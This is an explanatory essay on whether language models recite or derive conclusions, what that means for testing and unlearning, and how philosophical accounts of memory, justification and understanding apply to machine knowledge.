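# Recitation and knowledge in language models: what recalling a conclusion shows, and what it means for testing and unlearning

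## What is at issue when a model recites a conclusion?

A language model can state a conclusion in the same words whether it recites or derives it. Reciting means stating the conclusion from storage, without going through the reasons that support it. Deriving means reaching it from premises in steps, which the model may write out or carry out internally.

A model that answers 5,050 when asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 may well have stored the answer, because the sum is a stock classroom example. It may instead have applied the formula n(n+1)/2, which gives 100 × 101 ÷ 2. If it can do both, it isn't obvious which one produced the answer this time. Asking for the sum to 137 helps distinguish these cases. Hardly any text will contain that sum, so a model that returns 9,453 has probably calculated it. A model that gets the first sum right and the second wrong probably stored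 the first answer and has little ability to derive it, though it may know the formula and have made a mistake multiplying 137 by 69. The formula is usually remembered too, since few people prove it each time they use it. Because derivation nearly always starts from something remembered, the important distinction is whether the model remembers the conclusion itself or something that leads to it.

When a model gives a correct answer, we can ask whether it can produce the answer from storage and whether it could reach the answer without that storage. Someone testing a model's mathematics mostly cares about the second question, while someone who wants a model to forget a fact has to care about both.

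### Weights, chains of thought and unlearning

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. For text, a mistake is mostly a bad prediction of what comes next. If a sentence appears often enough, the adjustments make its continuation likely, and the model can then produce the sentence without consulting a document, even though the weights don't store a copy of the text as a file does. A fact is encoded if it is in the weights and at least one suitable prompt brings it out. Recall is retrieving an encoded fact when asked. Post-training, the later stage in which developers train on narrower material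 or reward good outputs, changes the same weights. Anything the model learns about how to add is also stored in these weights, and the training procedure doesn't label adjustments as answers or methods.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer. Developers often call it "thinking". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube". A model with one mentioned a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering with the coffee bean. Whether such text amounts to reasoning is still in dispute, as John Pavlus recounts in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

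A chain of thought is often the derivation of the answer, but not always. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave models short factual questions, most of which need no intermediate steps, and thinking still raised the share they got right. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Much of the further gain from real thinking seems to have come from related facts that the model listed before answering. In these cases the written thinking helped the model recall a stored fact.

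A bare answer also doesn't show that the model skipped the work. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes solve school-level word problems with no written steps, and considers whether they computed the answer internally or had met the problem in training. In the second case the test is contaminated, meaning that its questions or answers were in the training data. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish contamination from a milder case, in which the model has seen a great many problems of the same kind. A model that has seen three school-maths problems may still have to reason through a fourth, but after ten thousand it may only have to complete a familiar pattern. The same worry applies to the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 137, though getting the digits of 9,453 right takes some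 calculation however familiar the format.

Unlearning is changing a trained model so that specified data, facts or abilities no longer affect what it can do. The usual reasons are privacy (a person wants their details removed), copyright (a publisher objects to a model that reproduces its books) and hazardous knowledge, such as steps towards a weapon. Developers can also try to keep such material out by curating the training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives much the same reasons for doing this. Once a model has trained on the material, though, there is no file to delete, and people also disagree about whether existing methods remove the information from the weights or only block the answer.

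### How a derived result ends up in storage

A model can recite a derived result only if somebody or something has already derived it. Usually people worked out the result, such as 5,050, and wrote it down, and the training text includes it. The model may never have gone through the reasons for the result, and the text may not have contained them.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) reports a possible case of recitation. The researchers took 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out an unfamiliar language from example sentences, and deleted some of the sentences. Three leading models still gave some answers that nobody could derive from what was left. The models may have stored the published solutions or relied on patterns from better-documented languages, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

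Alternatively, the model may have worked out the conclusion itself before developers trained it on the result. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model reasons its way to an answer and is then trained to give that answer immediately, without a chain of thought. The training uses no answer key, so the model learns its own conclusions, including the mistaken ones. According to the paper, the model absorbs the chain's computation into a single pass through the network. If so, the quick answer is still derived, but the derivation is hidden. For questions in the training set, the model could equally have stored the answers. Success on questions outside that set would be evidence for the paper's explanation.

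Two papers describe looser versions. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024), a model writes out statements that a document implies or contradicts, picks the consistent subset most likely to be true, and trains on that. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the implications of short passages, then asked it questions without showing it the passages. A separate, related model had written the implications, so strictly speaking, the model was trained on another model's conclusions.

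A model can also recite an earlier result without being trained on it, by reading it from its context (the text it is currently processing) or from notes in a file. AI agents, models that work through long tasks with tools, do this routinely. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) explains that with task notes, a long job doesn't depend on the model working out its progress again. *Memorix* (2026) lists generated patches, tool outputs and intermediate results among the things agents leave behind and often re-read in later sessions.

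Notes tend to record a conclusion without the reasons for it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store short lessons from past runs, which are guesses based on whether a run succeeded or failed. One lesson held that a household task with a lamp ends once the object sits beside the lit lamp. The run that produced the lesson contradicts it, but an agent that has only the lesson can't check this. With the lesson, the agent failed a task that it solves without memory. The researchers collected 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of them to a lesson the agent had followed, and in 70 cases the lesson was wrong.

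The researchers then linked each lesson to a record of its run and told the agent when to consult it. The rate at which the agent failed tasks it could otherwise do fell modestly, from 6.5% to 4.5%. Rerunning the agent without memory gave a rate of 9.7%, so much of this failure is ordinary variation between runs.

An experimenter can test whether an agent could manage without its notes by taking them away, as Lee and colleagues did for comparison, but a conclusion in the weights is harder to remove.

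### Four states, and what one question reveals

A derivable fact is one that follows from other available facts and rules. A model can be in any of four states with respect to such a fact.

| | Can derive it | Cannot derive it |
|---|---|---|
| **Can recall it** | Has stored 5,050 as the sum to 100, and gets other such sums right too | Has stored 5,050, and fails at every other such sum |
| **Cannot recall it** | Has never stored the sum to 137, and works out 9,453 | Has never seen the plain text of a strongly encrypted message, and cannot decrypt it |

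The encrypted message example comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The message has an answer, but finding it takes more computation than any model has. In a less extreme case, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, though the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a chain of thought, spells the word out and counts correctly. So whether a model can derive an answer may depend on how much computation it can use, and a claim that it "can derive" one needs to specify that amount.

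A right answer to a single question doesn't show whether a model can recall the fact, derive it, or do both. On multiple-choice tests, a model that can do neither may also guess correctly. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 models and estimated that lucky guesses made up roughly 12% of correct answers on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and up to 57% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A wrong answer isn't conclusive either. Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to a hundred answers per question and found that models with thinking switched on produced correct answers that were practically out of reach without it.

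Someone unlearning a fact wants at least to stop the model from recalling it. Whether the model may still derive the fact depends on why they want it gone. If the complaint is that a model reproduces a copyrighted page, it probably doesn't matter that the model can still work out what the page explains. If the fact is a hazardous recipe, it matters a great deal, and the model should be able to neither recall nor derive it. Privacy looks closer to the second case, since an address isn't private if a model can piece it together from other details. But blocking derivation can also stop the model from deriving many other facts, because it uses the same abilities to reach them. For example, preventing a model from working out the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 would mean removing its ability to add.

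### Facts with nothing to derive

All of this assumes that the conclusion can be derived, but many facts can't be. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, contrast systematic facts with arbitrary ones. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic because it follows from rules that a model can learn, whether or not the comparison appeared in training. The fact that a particular woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday is arbitrary, so a model that asserts it is guessing unless the training text mentions it.

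Birthdays are arbitrary in the same way, and Kalai and colleagues put a number on the guessing. Suppose that training contains N statements of people's birthdays, and let s be the share of them about a person whose birthday appears exactly once. Following an idea of Alan Turing's, s estimates how much of the subject never turned up at all. With at least 99% probability, a model fresh from pre-training then obeys

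error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where 364 is the number of wrong dates available for each person, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the real frequencies. With plenty of data and a small δ, the subtracted terms nearly vanish. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, one should expect errors on at least about 20% of them. (A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large.) Better reasoning can't get round the bound, because it assumes that the dates are random and have nothing to do with one another.

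The difference between derivable and arbitrary facts also affects how models respond to disagreement. Hussain and Nielbo had each model answer alone, then told it that several other models unanimously preferred a different answer. They sorted MMLU's 57 subjects into 20 where a model can work the answer out, chiefly mathematics and the physical sciences, and 37 that depend on recall. On the derivable subjects, reasoning before answering made models 7.2 percentage points more likely to keep a right answer against a wrong group, and 9.6 points more likely to adopt the group's right answer when their own had been wrong. On the recall subjects the changes were +0.9 and −1.3 points, neither distinguishable from zero. A model that can derive an answer has a way to check the group's, which a model recalling a date lacks. The researchers sorted the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across their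 datasets, so the result calls for some caution, although a rater who knew nothing of the study agreed with them on 56 of the 57.

The border isn't sharp for individual facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of where Oasis played its first show. A model that hasn't encoded this fact might still infer "the Boardwalk" from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there, and that it hosted early gigs by new bands. This inference is a good guess rather than a proof, because the premises would fit other clubs too. A birth year can be easier to derive. If the model has encoded that someone turned 30 in 1990, subtraction gives 1960.

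For most people's birth years, a model will have no neighbouring fact from which to work out the year, so the useful questions are about the stored fact itself. One is whether the model still gives the correct year when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Another is whether the model can use the year, for example to tell whether the person was old enough to vote in a particular election.

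## Does someone who has forgotten the reasons still know the conclusion?

Many adults can state Pythagoras's theorem, and far fewer can prove it. Some of them could prove it once, at school, and have kept the theorem while losing the proof, so now they can only recite it. There is a short argument that they no longer know it:

1. Knowing a derived conclusion requires having the reasons for it.
2. Someone who only recites the conclusion no longer has those reasons.
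3. So the reciter doesn't know the conclusion.

Philosophers have worked on the problem behind this sceptical argument for decades, nearly always with people in mind. They mostly discuss justification, meaning whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, such as good evidence or a trustworthy source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* gives the usual account, in which a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, she has justification for it, and the justification doesn't lead her to the truth by accident. For example, you might see a man dressed as a postal worker and conclude that your post is coming soon. He is only trying out a costume, but the real postal worker happens to be round the corner. Your belief is reasonable, but it is true only by accident, so you don't know that your post is coming.

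In the case of the forgotten proof, nobody doubts that the theorem is true or that the person believes it, so the argument depends mainly on whether the belief is still justified. What a language model would need to meet such conditions is a separate question.

### Why reasons seem necessary

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a man who has never walked the road to Larisa, but has a true opinion about it, will guide travellers as well as a man who knows the way. Meno wonders why anyone should then prize knowledge more than true opinion. Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless somebody tied them up. He says true opinions also run away until someone fastens them "with causal reasoning", in W.R.M. Lamb's translation, and that they then become knowledge and stay in place.

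This passage gives the sceptical argument only partial support. Socrates values the reasons because they stop the opinion from leaving, but a woman who learned the theorem at fourteen and still believes it at sixty has kept her opinion without them. A clever fallacy would probably shake her belief more easily than that of someone who can check the proof, but a good memory may still make it fairly stable. Socrates also offers his account as a conjecture, and claims to know only that knowledge and right opinion differ.

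Earlier in the dialogue, he asks a slave boy for the side of a square with twice the area of a two-foot square. The boy guesses four feet, which gives sixteen square feet, and then three, which gives nine. After more questions he agrees that the answer is the diagonal of the original square. Socrates won't yet call this knowledge. The boy has true notions "as in a dream", in Benjamin Jowett's translation of Plato, and will know once someone has asked him the same questions often and in different forms. This is a more demanding standard than the one in the sceptical argument, since the boy has only just been through the reasons. (Plato calls the fastening of an opinion "recollection", but he means drawing out a truth by working through it, which is closer to derivation than to recall.)

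Descartes noticed that memory also plays a part inside a proof. His *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* describes two sure ways to knowledge: intuition, which is seeing at once that something must be so, and deduction, which moves from one such insight to the next. Nobody can see all the links of a long deduction at once, so the reasoner has to remember that each one held, and the certainty of the deduction depends on that memory. Someone who has learned separately how A relates to B, B to C, C to D, and D to E can't see how A relates to E unless he remembers all four relations. Because Descartes thought memory was weak and prone to fade, he recommended running through the chain repeatedly until one can pass from the first link to the last so quickly that one hardly relies on memory.

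That reduces the reliance on memory but doesn't end it. A mathematician at line forty of a proof trusts that line three was sound, although she no longer has the reasons for it in mind. Tyler Burge, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, wrote, "Any reasoning in time must rely on memory". If having the reasons means having them all in mind together, the mathematician doesn't know her theorem even when she finishes proving it, and long proofs never give anyone knowledge.

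A defender of the argument could relax the requirement, so that having the reasons means being able to go back to them. The mathematician can do this, but the person who forgot her proof can't. The defender then has to explain why memory can support line three for an hour but not the last line for ten years. The defender could answer that memories fade, but fading is gradual, and the argument was supposed to show that the reciter doesn't know the conclusion at all.

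### Forgotten evidence

People also forget their reasons for beliefs that nobody would try to prove. In *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, Frise (2016) gives the example of his belief that fainting goats exist. He can't recall how he learned it. Most people can't recall how they learned the capital of Peru or the boiling point of water either. If losing the reasons meant losing the knowledge, people would know very little. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a problem for theories of justification to solve, and they call it the problem of forgotten evidence. They usually credit it to Gilbert Harman, though George Pappas discussed it earlier. Alvin Goldman later used it against internalism, the view that a person's justification depends only on her own mental life.

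Internalists can reply that the forgetful person has other reasons. Suppose you have forgotten how you learned that a man's name is Fred. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that you still have reason to think that you usually form beliefs on good grounds and that your memory is fairly accurate. Both support your belief about his name. Someone who remembers having once proved a theorem has an even stronger reason to believe it, because theorems, unlike facts such as where a car is parked, don't stop being true. So the reciter may have forgotten the proof and still have reasons for the conclusion, though they are less direct and probably weaker.

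John Pollock's simpler answer is that seeming to remember something is enough to give a person prima facie justification for believing it, meaning she is justified unless she has some reason to doubt it. Philosophers who accept this disagree about why seeming to remember justifies belief. Some point to what the experience is like, some to the way it persists even against contrary evidence, and some to the fact that it indicates she once believed the thing with justification.

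At any moment, people are recollecting almost none of what they believe, so seeming recollection can support only a few of their beliefs. A mathematician in dreamless sleep recollects nothing, yet it would be strange if she stopped knowing her theorems every night. Some philosophers therefore hold that being disposed to recollect something is enough to justify believing it. It is fair to ask why a disposition should count as evidence, as Matthew McGrath and Thomas Senor have done, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

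Goldman's own solution doesn't require the person to have any reasons now. He is a process reliabilist, so he thinks a belief's justification depends on whether the process that forms or keeps it tends to produce true beliefs. Memory can't turn a false belief into a true one, so it only has to be conditionally reliable, meaning that when true beliefs go in, true beliefs usually come out. If memory meets that condition and the belief was justified when it went in, the belief is still justified after the person forgets the proof.

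This solution depends on how memory works. Psychologists gave up the idea of memory as a storehouse during the twentieth century, because remembering partly rebuilds what a person learned and mixes in background information. Kourken Michaelian argues that memory is still reliable. Sven Bernecker and Thomas Grundmann argue that losing detail can even help, because a simplified belief may be more likely to be true. Theorems may be an exception, since Pythagoras's theorem becomes false if someone forgets the condition that the triangle has a right angle.

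The way people use the word "remember" also counts against the sceptical argument. It sounds odd to say that Sally remembers that she has visited Rhode Island but doesn't know that she has. Many philosophers conclude that remembering a fact is a way of knowing it. If so, a person who remembers the theorem knows it, and the sceptic has to say that she only seems to remember. Robert Audi and Bernecker reject this general claim. Suppose you remember that Plato taught Aristotle, and your friends, as a prank, give you convincing reasons to think that Plato never existed. They would say that you still remember the fact but no longer have the justification that knowledge requires. But this case gives the sceptic little support, because your friends have given you a reason to doubt, and the person who forgot her proof has only lost a reason to believe.

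### Whether the past counts

Goldman holds a historical theory of justification, in which a belief's past directly affects whether it is justified now. In a time-slice theory, the past matters only through its present effects, such as the evidence the person has and what she can still recall.

Thomas Kelly has defended historical theories with a case about reasoning that takes time. In an adapted version, two people add the whole numbers from 1 to 137 in their heads. One does it properly, and the other makes two mistakes that cancel out. Both get 9,453, and by then neither remembers the steps. Only the first seems justified, since the second reasoned badly. A time-slice theorist who is also an internalist can't say so, because nothing in their present minds differs.

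Frise describes a case that favours the time-slice view. Smith formed a justified belief a few weeks ago and has since forgotten all his evidence. At noon today, a duplicate of Smith comes into existence with the same experiences, beliefs and dispositions. The duplicate has no past from which to inherit justification, but it is hard to see why Smith's belief would be justified and the duplicate's not. If both are justified, something about the present justifies the duplicate's belief, and presumably Smith's as well.

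Frise uses this case against preservationism, which he calls an unchallenged orthodoxy and attributes to Burge, Goldman, Harman and several others. He defines it as the view that if a belief was justified when a person formed it, and she retains it in memory, it is prima facie justified later. On this view, the person who once proved the theorem is still justified in believing it, unless she has since found a reason to doubt it. Goldman defends the view by appealing to the reliability of memory. Harman and McGrath are epistemic conservatives, who think that believing something gives a person some reason to go on believing it. Burge, thinking about long deductions, holds that memory preserves the support for earlier steps while the reasoner works on later ones.

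Many philosophers use the same word for a separate claim, that memory can only preserve justification and never create it. Frise calls this claim anti-generativism, and those who reject it are generativists. A person can consistently think that memory preserves old justification and sometimes creates new justification.

Jennifer Lackey, a generativist, describes people who recall details they hadn't attended to. Suppose a witness sees a door without attending to its colour, and only that evening remembers that it was green and forms that belief. She had no earlier belief whose justification memory could have kept. Bernecker replies that seeing the door gave her the justification at the time, but she hadn't used it. Lackey and Bernecker also both describe someone who has a good reason to believe something and a misleading reason to doubt it. When she later forgets the reason for doubt, her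 belief becomes justified. Senor answers that memory has added no support, because the original support was always there and is just no longer outweighed.

The critics seem right about these cases, since in both the evidence came from a source other than memory. Either way, someone who has forgotten a good proof doesn't need memory to create justification, because she had it from the start. Generativism matters more to philosophers who rely on seeming recollection, since on their view seeming to recall something can justify a belief that nothing justified before.

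Preservationism has its own difficulties. Frise imagines Brown, who formed a belief from a textbook called *United States History* and has forgotten where the belief came from. She then discovers that the book is mostly false. If her belief stays justified, it is justified by evidence that she would have to reject if she remembered it. If it doesn't, she has lost her justification by learning something that, as far as she can tell, has nothing to do with the belief. Someone who forgot a proof and then hears that her old lecturer's notes were full of mistakes is in the same position.

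The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of Frise's objections. Suppose a person wonders whether something she believes is true, and nothing comes to mind. If memory preserves her justification anyway, she is as well justified as if she had recalled it clearly. But a dim recollection would presumably leave her less justified than a clear one, so she would be better justified if she recalled nothing than if she recalled it dimly.

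These objections are good, but they give little support to the sceptical argument. Frise points to Conee and Feldman's rival view that a disposition to recall something as known can justify believing it, and he thinks this view explains the forgetful person's justification more simply. So the two sides mostly disagree about why the belief is justified.

Laurence BonJour and Kelly argue that forgetting very strong evidence ought to lower a person's justification at least somewhat. This gives the sceptic some support. Knowledge takes fairly strong justification, so a person could have enough left to believe the conclusion reasonably but too little to know it. It isn't obvious exactly how much knowledge requires, but someone who has forgotten a proof and remembers passing an exam on it seems to have more than enough.

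### Bad reasons that are later forgotten

Suppose a student accepts a true theorem because it came to him in a dream, while his classmate proves it. Twenty years later, he has forgotten the dream and she has forgotten the proof. Both seem to remember the theorem and are equally confident in it, but neither has any idea where it came from. Philosophers call his case "forgotten defeat". A defeater is a reason to give up a belief or doubt one's grounds for it, but "forgotten defeat" also covers people who forget that they never had any grounds.

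Most philosophers who discuss these cases have firm and opposing opinions. Alexander Jackson would say of the dreamer, "garbage in, garbage out". Senor thinks that if forgetting good evidence doesn't lower a person's justification, forgetting contrary evidence shouldn't raise it.

Feldman and McGrath ask what the man ought to believe now. Giving up the theorem would be arbitrary, since he has no reason to do so. Suspending judgement looks just as arbitrary, because he has a clear recollection in favour of the theorem and nothing against it, so the remaining option is to believe it. Lackey adds that if the man knows he is generally careful about what he believes, this supports the belief even though he wasn't careful on this occasion. Sinan Dogramaci argues that we call beliefs unjustified to make people's testimony more trustworthy, and that this does no good when the person has forgotten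 how he came by the belief.

The case is hard because the easiest ways of defending the classmate also defend the dreamer. If seeming to recollect the theorem justifies her belief, it justifies his too. A historical theorist can treat them differently, but has to say that the dreamer's belief is unjustified because of something he has no way of discovering. Goldman's version gets this result because the dreamer's belief was unjustified when it entered memory. But as Frise later argued, the dreamer might also reconstruct the theorem through a reliable memory process that doesn't depend on his old belief, and a reliabilist would then have to count the belief as justified.

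One can agree with Feldman and McGrath about justification and still hold that the woman who once proved the theorem knows it while the man who dreamed it doesn't, though neither could tell the difference by looking inward. A dream that delivers a true theorem does so by luck, and knowledge excludes that kind of luck. Audi has suggested something close to this, that memory might create justification without creating knowledge. The sceptical argument can't explain any difference between the two people, because it considers only the reasons they have now, and neither has a proof. That seems to me to count against the argument, because it matters that she once proved the theorem.

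### Being told a theorem

Many people who can state Pythagoras's theorem never learned a proof. They learned the theorem from a teacher or a book. It is more natural to say that the teacher knew the theorem and passed the knowledge on than to say that these people never knew it. But if knowing a derived conclusion required having had its reasons at some point, they would never have known the theorem, and nobody would know most of what they learn from other people.

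On one common view, testimony can pass on knowledge the speaker has, but can't give a hearer knowledge the speaker lacks. Anti-generativists hold a very similar view of memory, that it can preserve knowledge but not create it. In both cases somebody once had the reasons, and the conclusion was passed to another person or kept until a later time without them.

Some philosophers go further and treat memory as testimony from one's past self, so that remembering is like reading one's own diary. David Barnett has a good objection. Suppose a person recalls two beliefs but has forgotten her reasons for both, and one originally had much better support than the other. A diary that states both conclusions and no reasons gives her equal grounds for each. If remembering were like reading that diary, the beliefs would have become equally justified even though she has learned nothing new. Brian Weatherson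 adds that a memory that something is so is evidence that it is so, whereas a person's report is primarily evidence about what that person reports.

An actual notebook is a harder case. Some philosophers argue that if a person relies on a notebook as others rely on memory, she can know what is written in it even before she looks it up. Michaelian objects that this comparison wrongly assumes that human memory simply stores information.

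None of this requires the person to be able to produce a proof. Someone who was told the theorem depends on other people in a way that someone who once proved it didn't. If the teacher was only guessing, the pupil doesn't know the theorem, however carefully she listened. Descartes thought little of this kind of learning. In the *Rules*, he says that writers contradict one another, and that counting how many hold each view won't settle who is right. Even if we memorize all the proofs that others have given, he says, we won't be mathematicians unless we can solve whatever problem comes up. His complaint is strong, but it isn't really about whether someone who learned the theorem this way knows it.

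### Knowing and understanding

The complaint makes more sense as one about understanding, which Jonathan Kvanvig, Alison Hills and Duncan Pritchard all distinguish from knowledge. Pritchard's example is a child whose house has burned down and whose father tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child now knows why the house burned down, because someone who knows told him. But he doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

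Kvanvig describes understanding as grasping how the parts of a body of information fit together and explain one another. According to Hills, someone who understands why something is so has the ability to follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons, even in similar cases where the reasons and conclusion are slightly different.

The sceptical argument is much stronger when it is about understanding rather than knowledge. Understanding why a theorem holds requires grasping the reasons for it, and someone who can only recite the theorem doesn't grasp them. The replies from the debate about memory appeal to a reliable memory, a clear recollection or a belief that was justified in the past. These all bear on whether the theorem is true, but they don't enable her to explain it or to work out what changes when the triangle has no right angle.

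Still, a person who has forgotten a proof may be able to rebuild it in ten minutes, and by Hills's standard she understands the theorem. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's regeneration test, which asks whether someone could find a belief again after losing it, tests for the same ability.) Conversely, a student can learn a proof by heart and recite every line but be unable to prove anything else, like the person Descartes had in mind. Asking the student the same questions in different forms, as Socrates proposed doing with the slave boy, would reveal this fairly quickly. So reciting the reasons along with the conclusion isn't enough for understanding either.

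Reductionists such as Paulina Sliwa and Christoph Kelp think that understanding consists of knowledge. They can say that Pritchard's child is missing some facts, such as that a bad connection can overheat and that heat can set wood alight. Once he knows these facts and how they are connected, he understands the fire, and until then he understands it a little. Similarly, the woman who forgot her proof still knows that the theorem is true but no longer knows why. On this account, she has lost some ordinary knowledge.

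Kvanvig thinks that someone could acquire an accurate and well-connected account of a subject by luck, and so understand it without knowing it. Reductionists such as Stephen Grimm argue that the kind of luck that rules out knowledge also rules out understanding. This dispute matters little here, since both sides agree that someone who has forgotten a theorem's proof can't explain the theorem.

The abilities on Hills's list are a more serious problem for reductionists, because being able to do something may not consist in knowing facts. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to swim, for example, is just a matter of knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that know-how and factual knowledge depend on different memory systems, and that people with dementia can keep certain skills after losing related facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions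 an artist who lost his language through brain damage and could still paint. If extending a proof to a new case is a skill like these, then no collection of known facts amounts to understanding. But proving things isn't much like painting or swimming, because each step relies on facts that the prover can state, and someone who lost all of those facts probably couldn't keep the skill.

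## What would a language model need in order to know a fact?

A language model that completes "The capital of Germany is ___" with "Berlin" may answer "Hamburg" if the sentence is reworded. Yet researchers often say that a model knows a fact if it can complete a sentence like this. To find better definitions, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five accounts of knowledge from philosophy and turned each into a condition that a language model could meet or fail. They also asked philosophers and computer scientists which accounts they agreed with.

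The accounts are easiest to compare on particular cases. Suppose one model can state Pythagoras's theorem and use it to find the longest side of a right triangle, but can't prove it. A second model has never stored the theorem and proves it from scratch each time the question comes up. A third, imaginary machine stores every answer in a list, including the proof.

### A machine that looks everything up

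The imaginary machine comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). People can type only a finite number of strings of English sentences in an hour. Block supposes that a large team of programmers goes through these strings and keeps those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person then types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence.

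The machine would reply sensibly for an hour whatever anyone typed, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even if programmers are behind everything it does, just as people have their own intelligence even though their parents did a lot to produce it. He compares his machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant games are no evidence that he can play chess.

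Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^80 strings of twenty words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are gibberish, but an hour's conversation is much longer than twenty words. Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is arguing against the view that being able to respond sensibly is enough for intelligence. The machine is also a good test for accounts of knowledge, since it recites everything it prints. If Aunt Bertha taught geometry, the machine can recite Pythagoras's theorem and its proof.

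### Believing everything that follows

Crispin Sartwell thinks that knowledge is simply true belief. A lucky guess doesn't count, because for him a guess isn't a belief. Beliefs come in systems, so nobody can believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, without having some related beliefs about numbers. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a formal definition. A model believes a statement if it gives the statement high confidence compared with the alternatives, such as Berlin compared with Hamburg. It knows a statement p if p is true and

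1. the model believes p,
2. for every q that follows from p, the model believes q, and
3. there is no q that the model believes and that implies not-p.

They tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that the statement is true and that platypuses have fur, which follows from it. But it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. Those two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model fails the third condition and doesn't know that platypuses are mammals.

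This seems harsh, because the model may not have contradicted itself. People also say that mammals don't lay eggs, and they don't usually mean that there are no exceptions. When Fierro and colleagues asked the same model to explain step by step, it wrote that platypuses lay eggs instead of bearing live young "like most other mammals".

The second condition has a more serious problem, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Every statement has infinitely many consequences. For example, "platypuses are mammals" implies "platypuses are mammals or the moon is made of cheese", and any other statement could follow the "or". Every logical truth also follows from every statement, including logical truths too long for anyone to read. Anyone who knew the rules of arithmetic would have to know the prime factors of every number, but some widely used encryption works only because nobody can find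 the factors of certain very large numbers. No person or model meets this condition, and neither does the imaginary machine, since its list covers only what people can type in an hour.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* describes a weaker principle, that a person knows a claim if she knows it follows from something else she knows. This avoids the problem with prime factors, because she doesn't know which factors follow. Some philosophers reject even this principle. It would also be awkward as a test for models, because the tester would first have to establish that the model knows one claim follows from another, which is itself a claim about what the model knows.

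### Believing what matters

Another solution is to count only the relevant consequences. For J.L. Austin, knowing something means being able to make correct and relevant assertions about it. In the version that Fierro and colleagues formalise, a model knows a true statement p if it believes p and

P(the model believes q | q follows from p) > 0.95

where q is a relevant statement and 0.95 is an example of a threshold. (Elsewhere they require that the model probably knows both p and q in Sartwell's sense. Taken literally, that would bring all the other consequences back in.)

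For Pythagoras's theorem, one relevant consequence is that a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 has a long side of 13. A tester can skip consequences that bring in unrelated subjects, such as the moon. A model that answers 39 of 40 relevant questions correctly scores 97.5% and passes, at least on those questions. Llama-3 also passes on platypuses, according to Fierro and colleagues, because its belief that mammals don't lay eggs is right about nearly all mammals. Researchers who edit facts in models already run similar tests. After changing which football team a model names for Lionel Messi, they check whether it also gives the right league and country of residence.

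Someone still has to decide which consequences are relevant. Fierro and colleagues suggest that they could be the ones that bear on p itself or the ones that matter for a particular task. If relevance depends on the task, a model could know a law for the purpose of sorting court cases but not for drafting a contract. This task-specific knowledge may be close to what most people testing a model want to find out about, although the idea sounds odd.

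The model that can't prove Pythagoras's theorem passes this test if it can use the theorem, because the test covers only what follows from the theorem, not how to derive it. The model that proves the theorem afresh also passes if the tester measures its confidence after the proof. The imaginary machine doesn't assign confidence to anything, but a tester could count how often it would print one answer rather than another. By that measure, it passes whenever its list covers the relevant questions.

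### Asking where the belief came from

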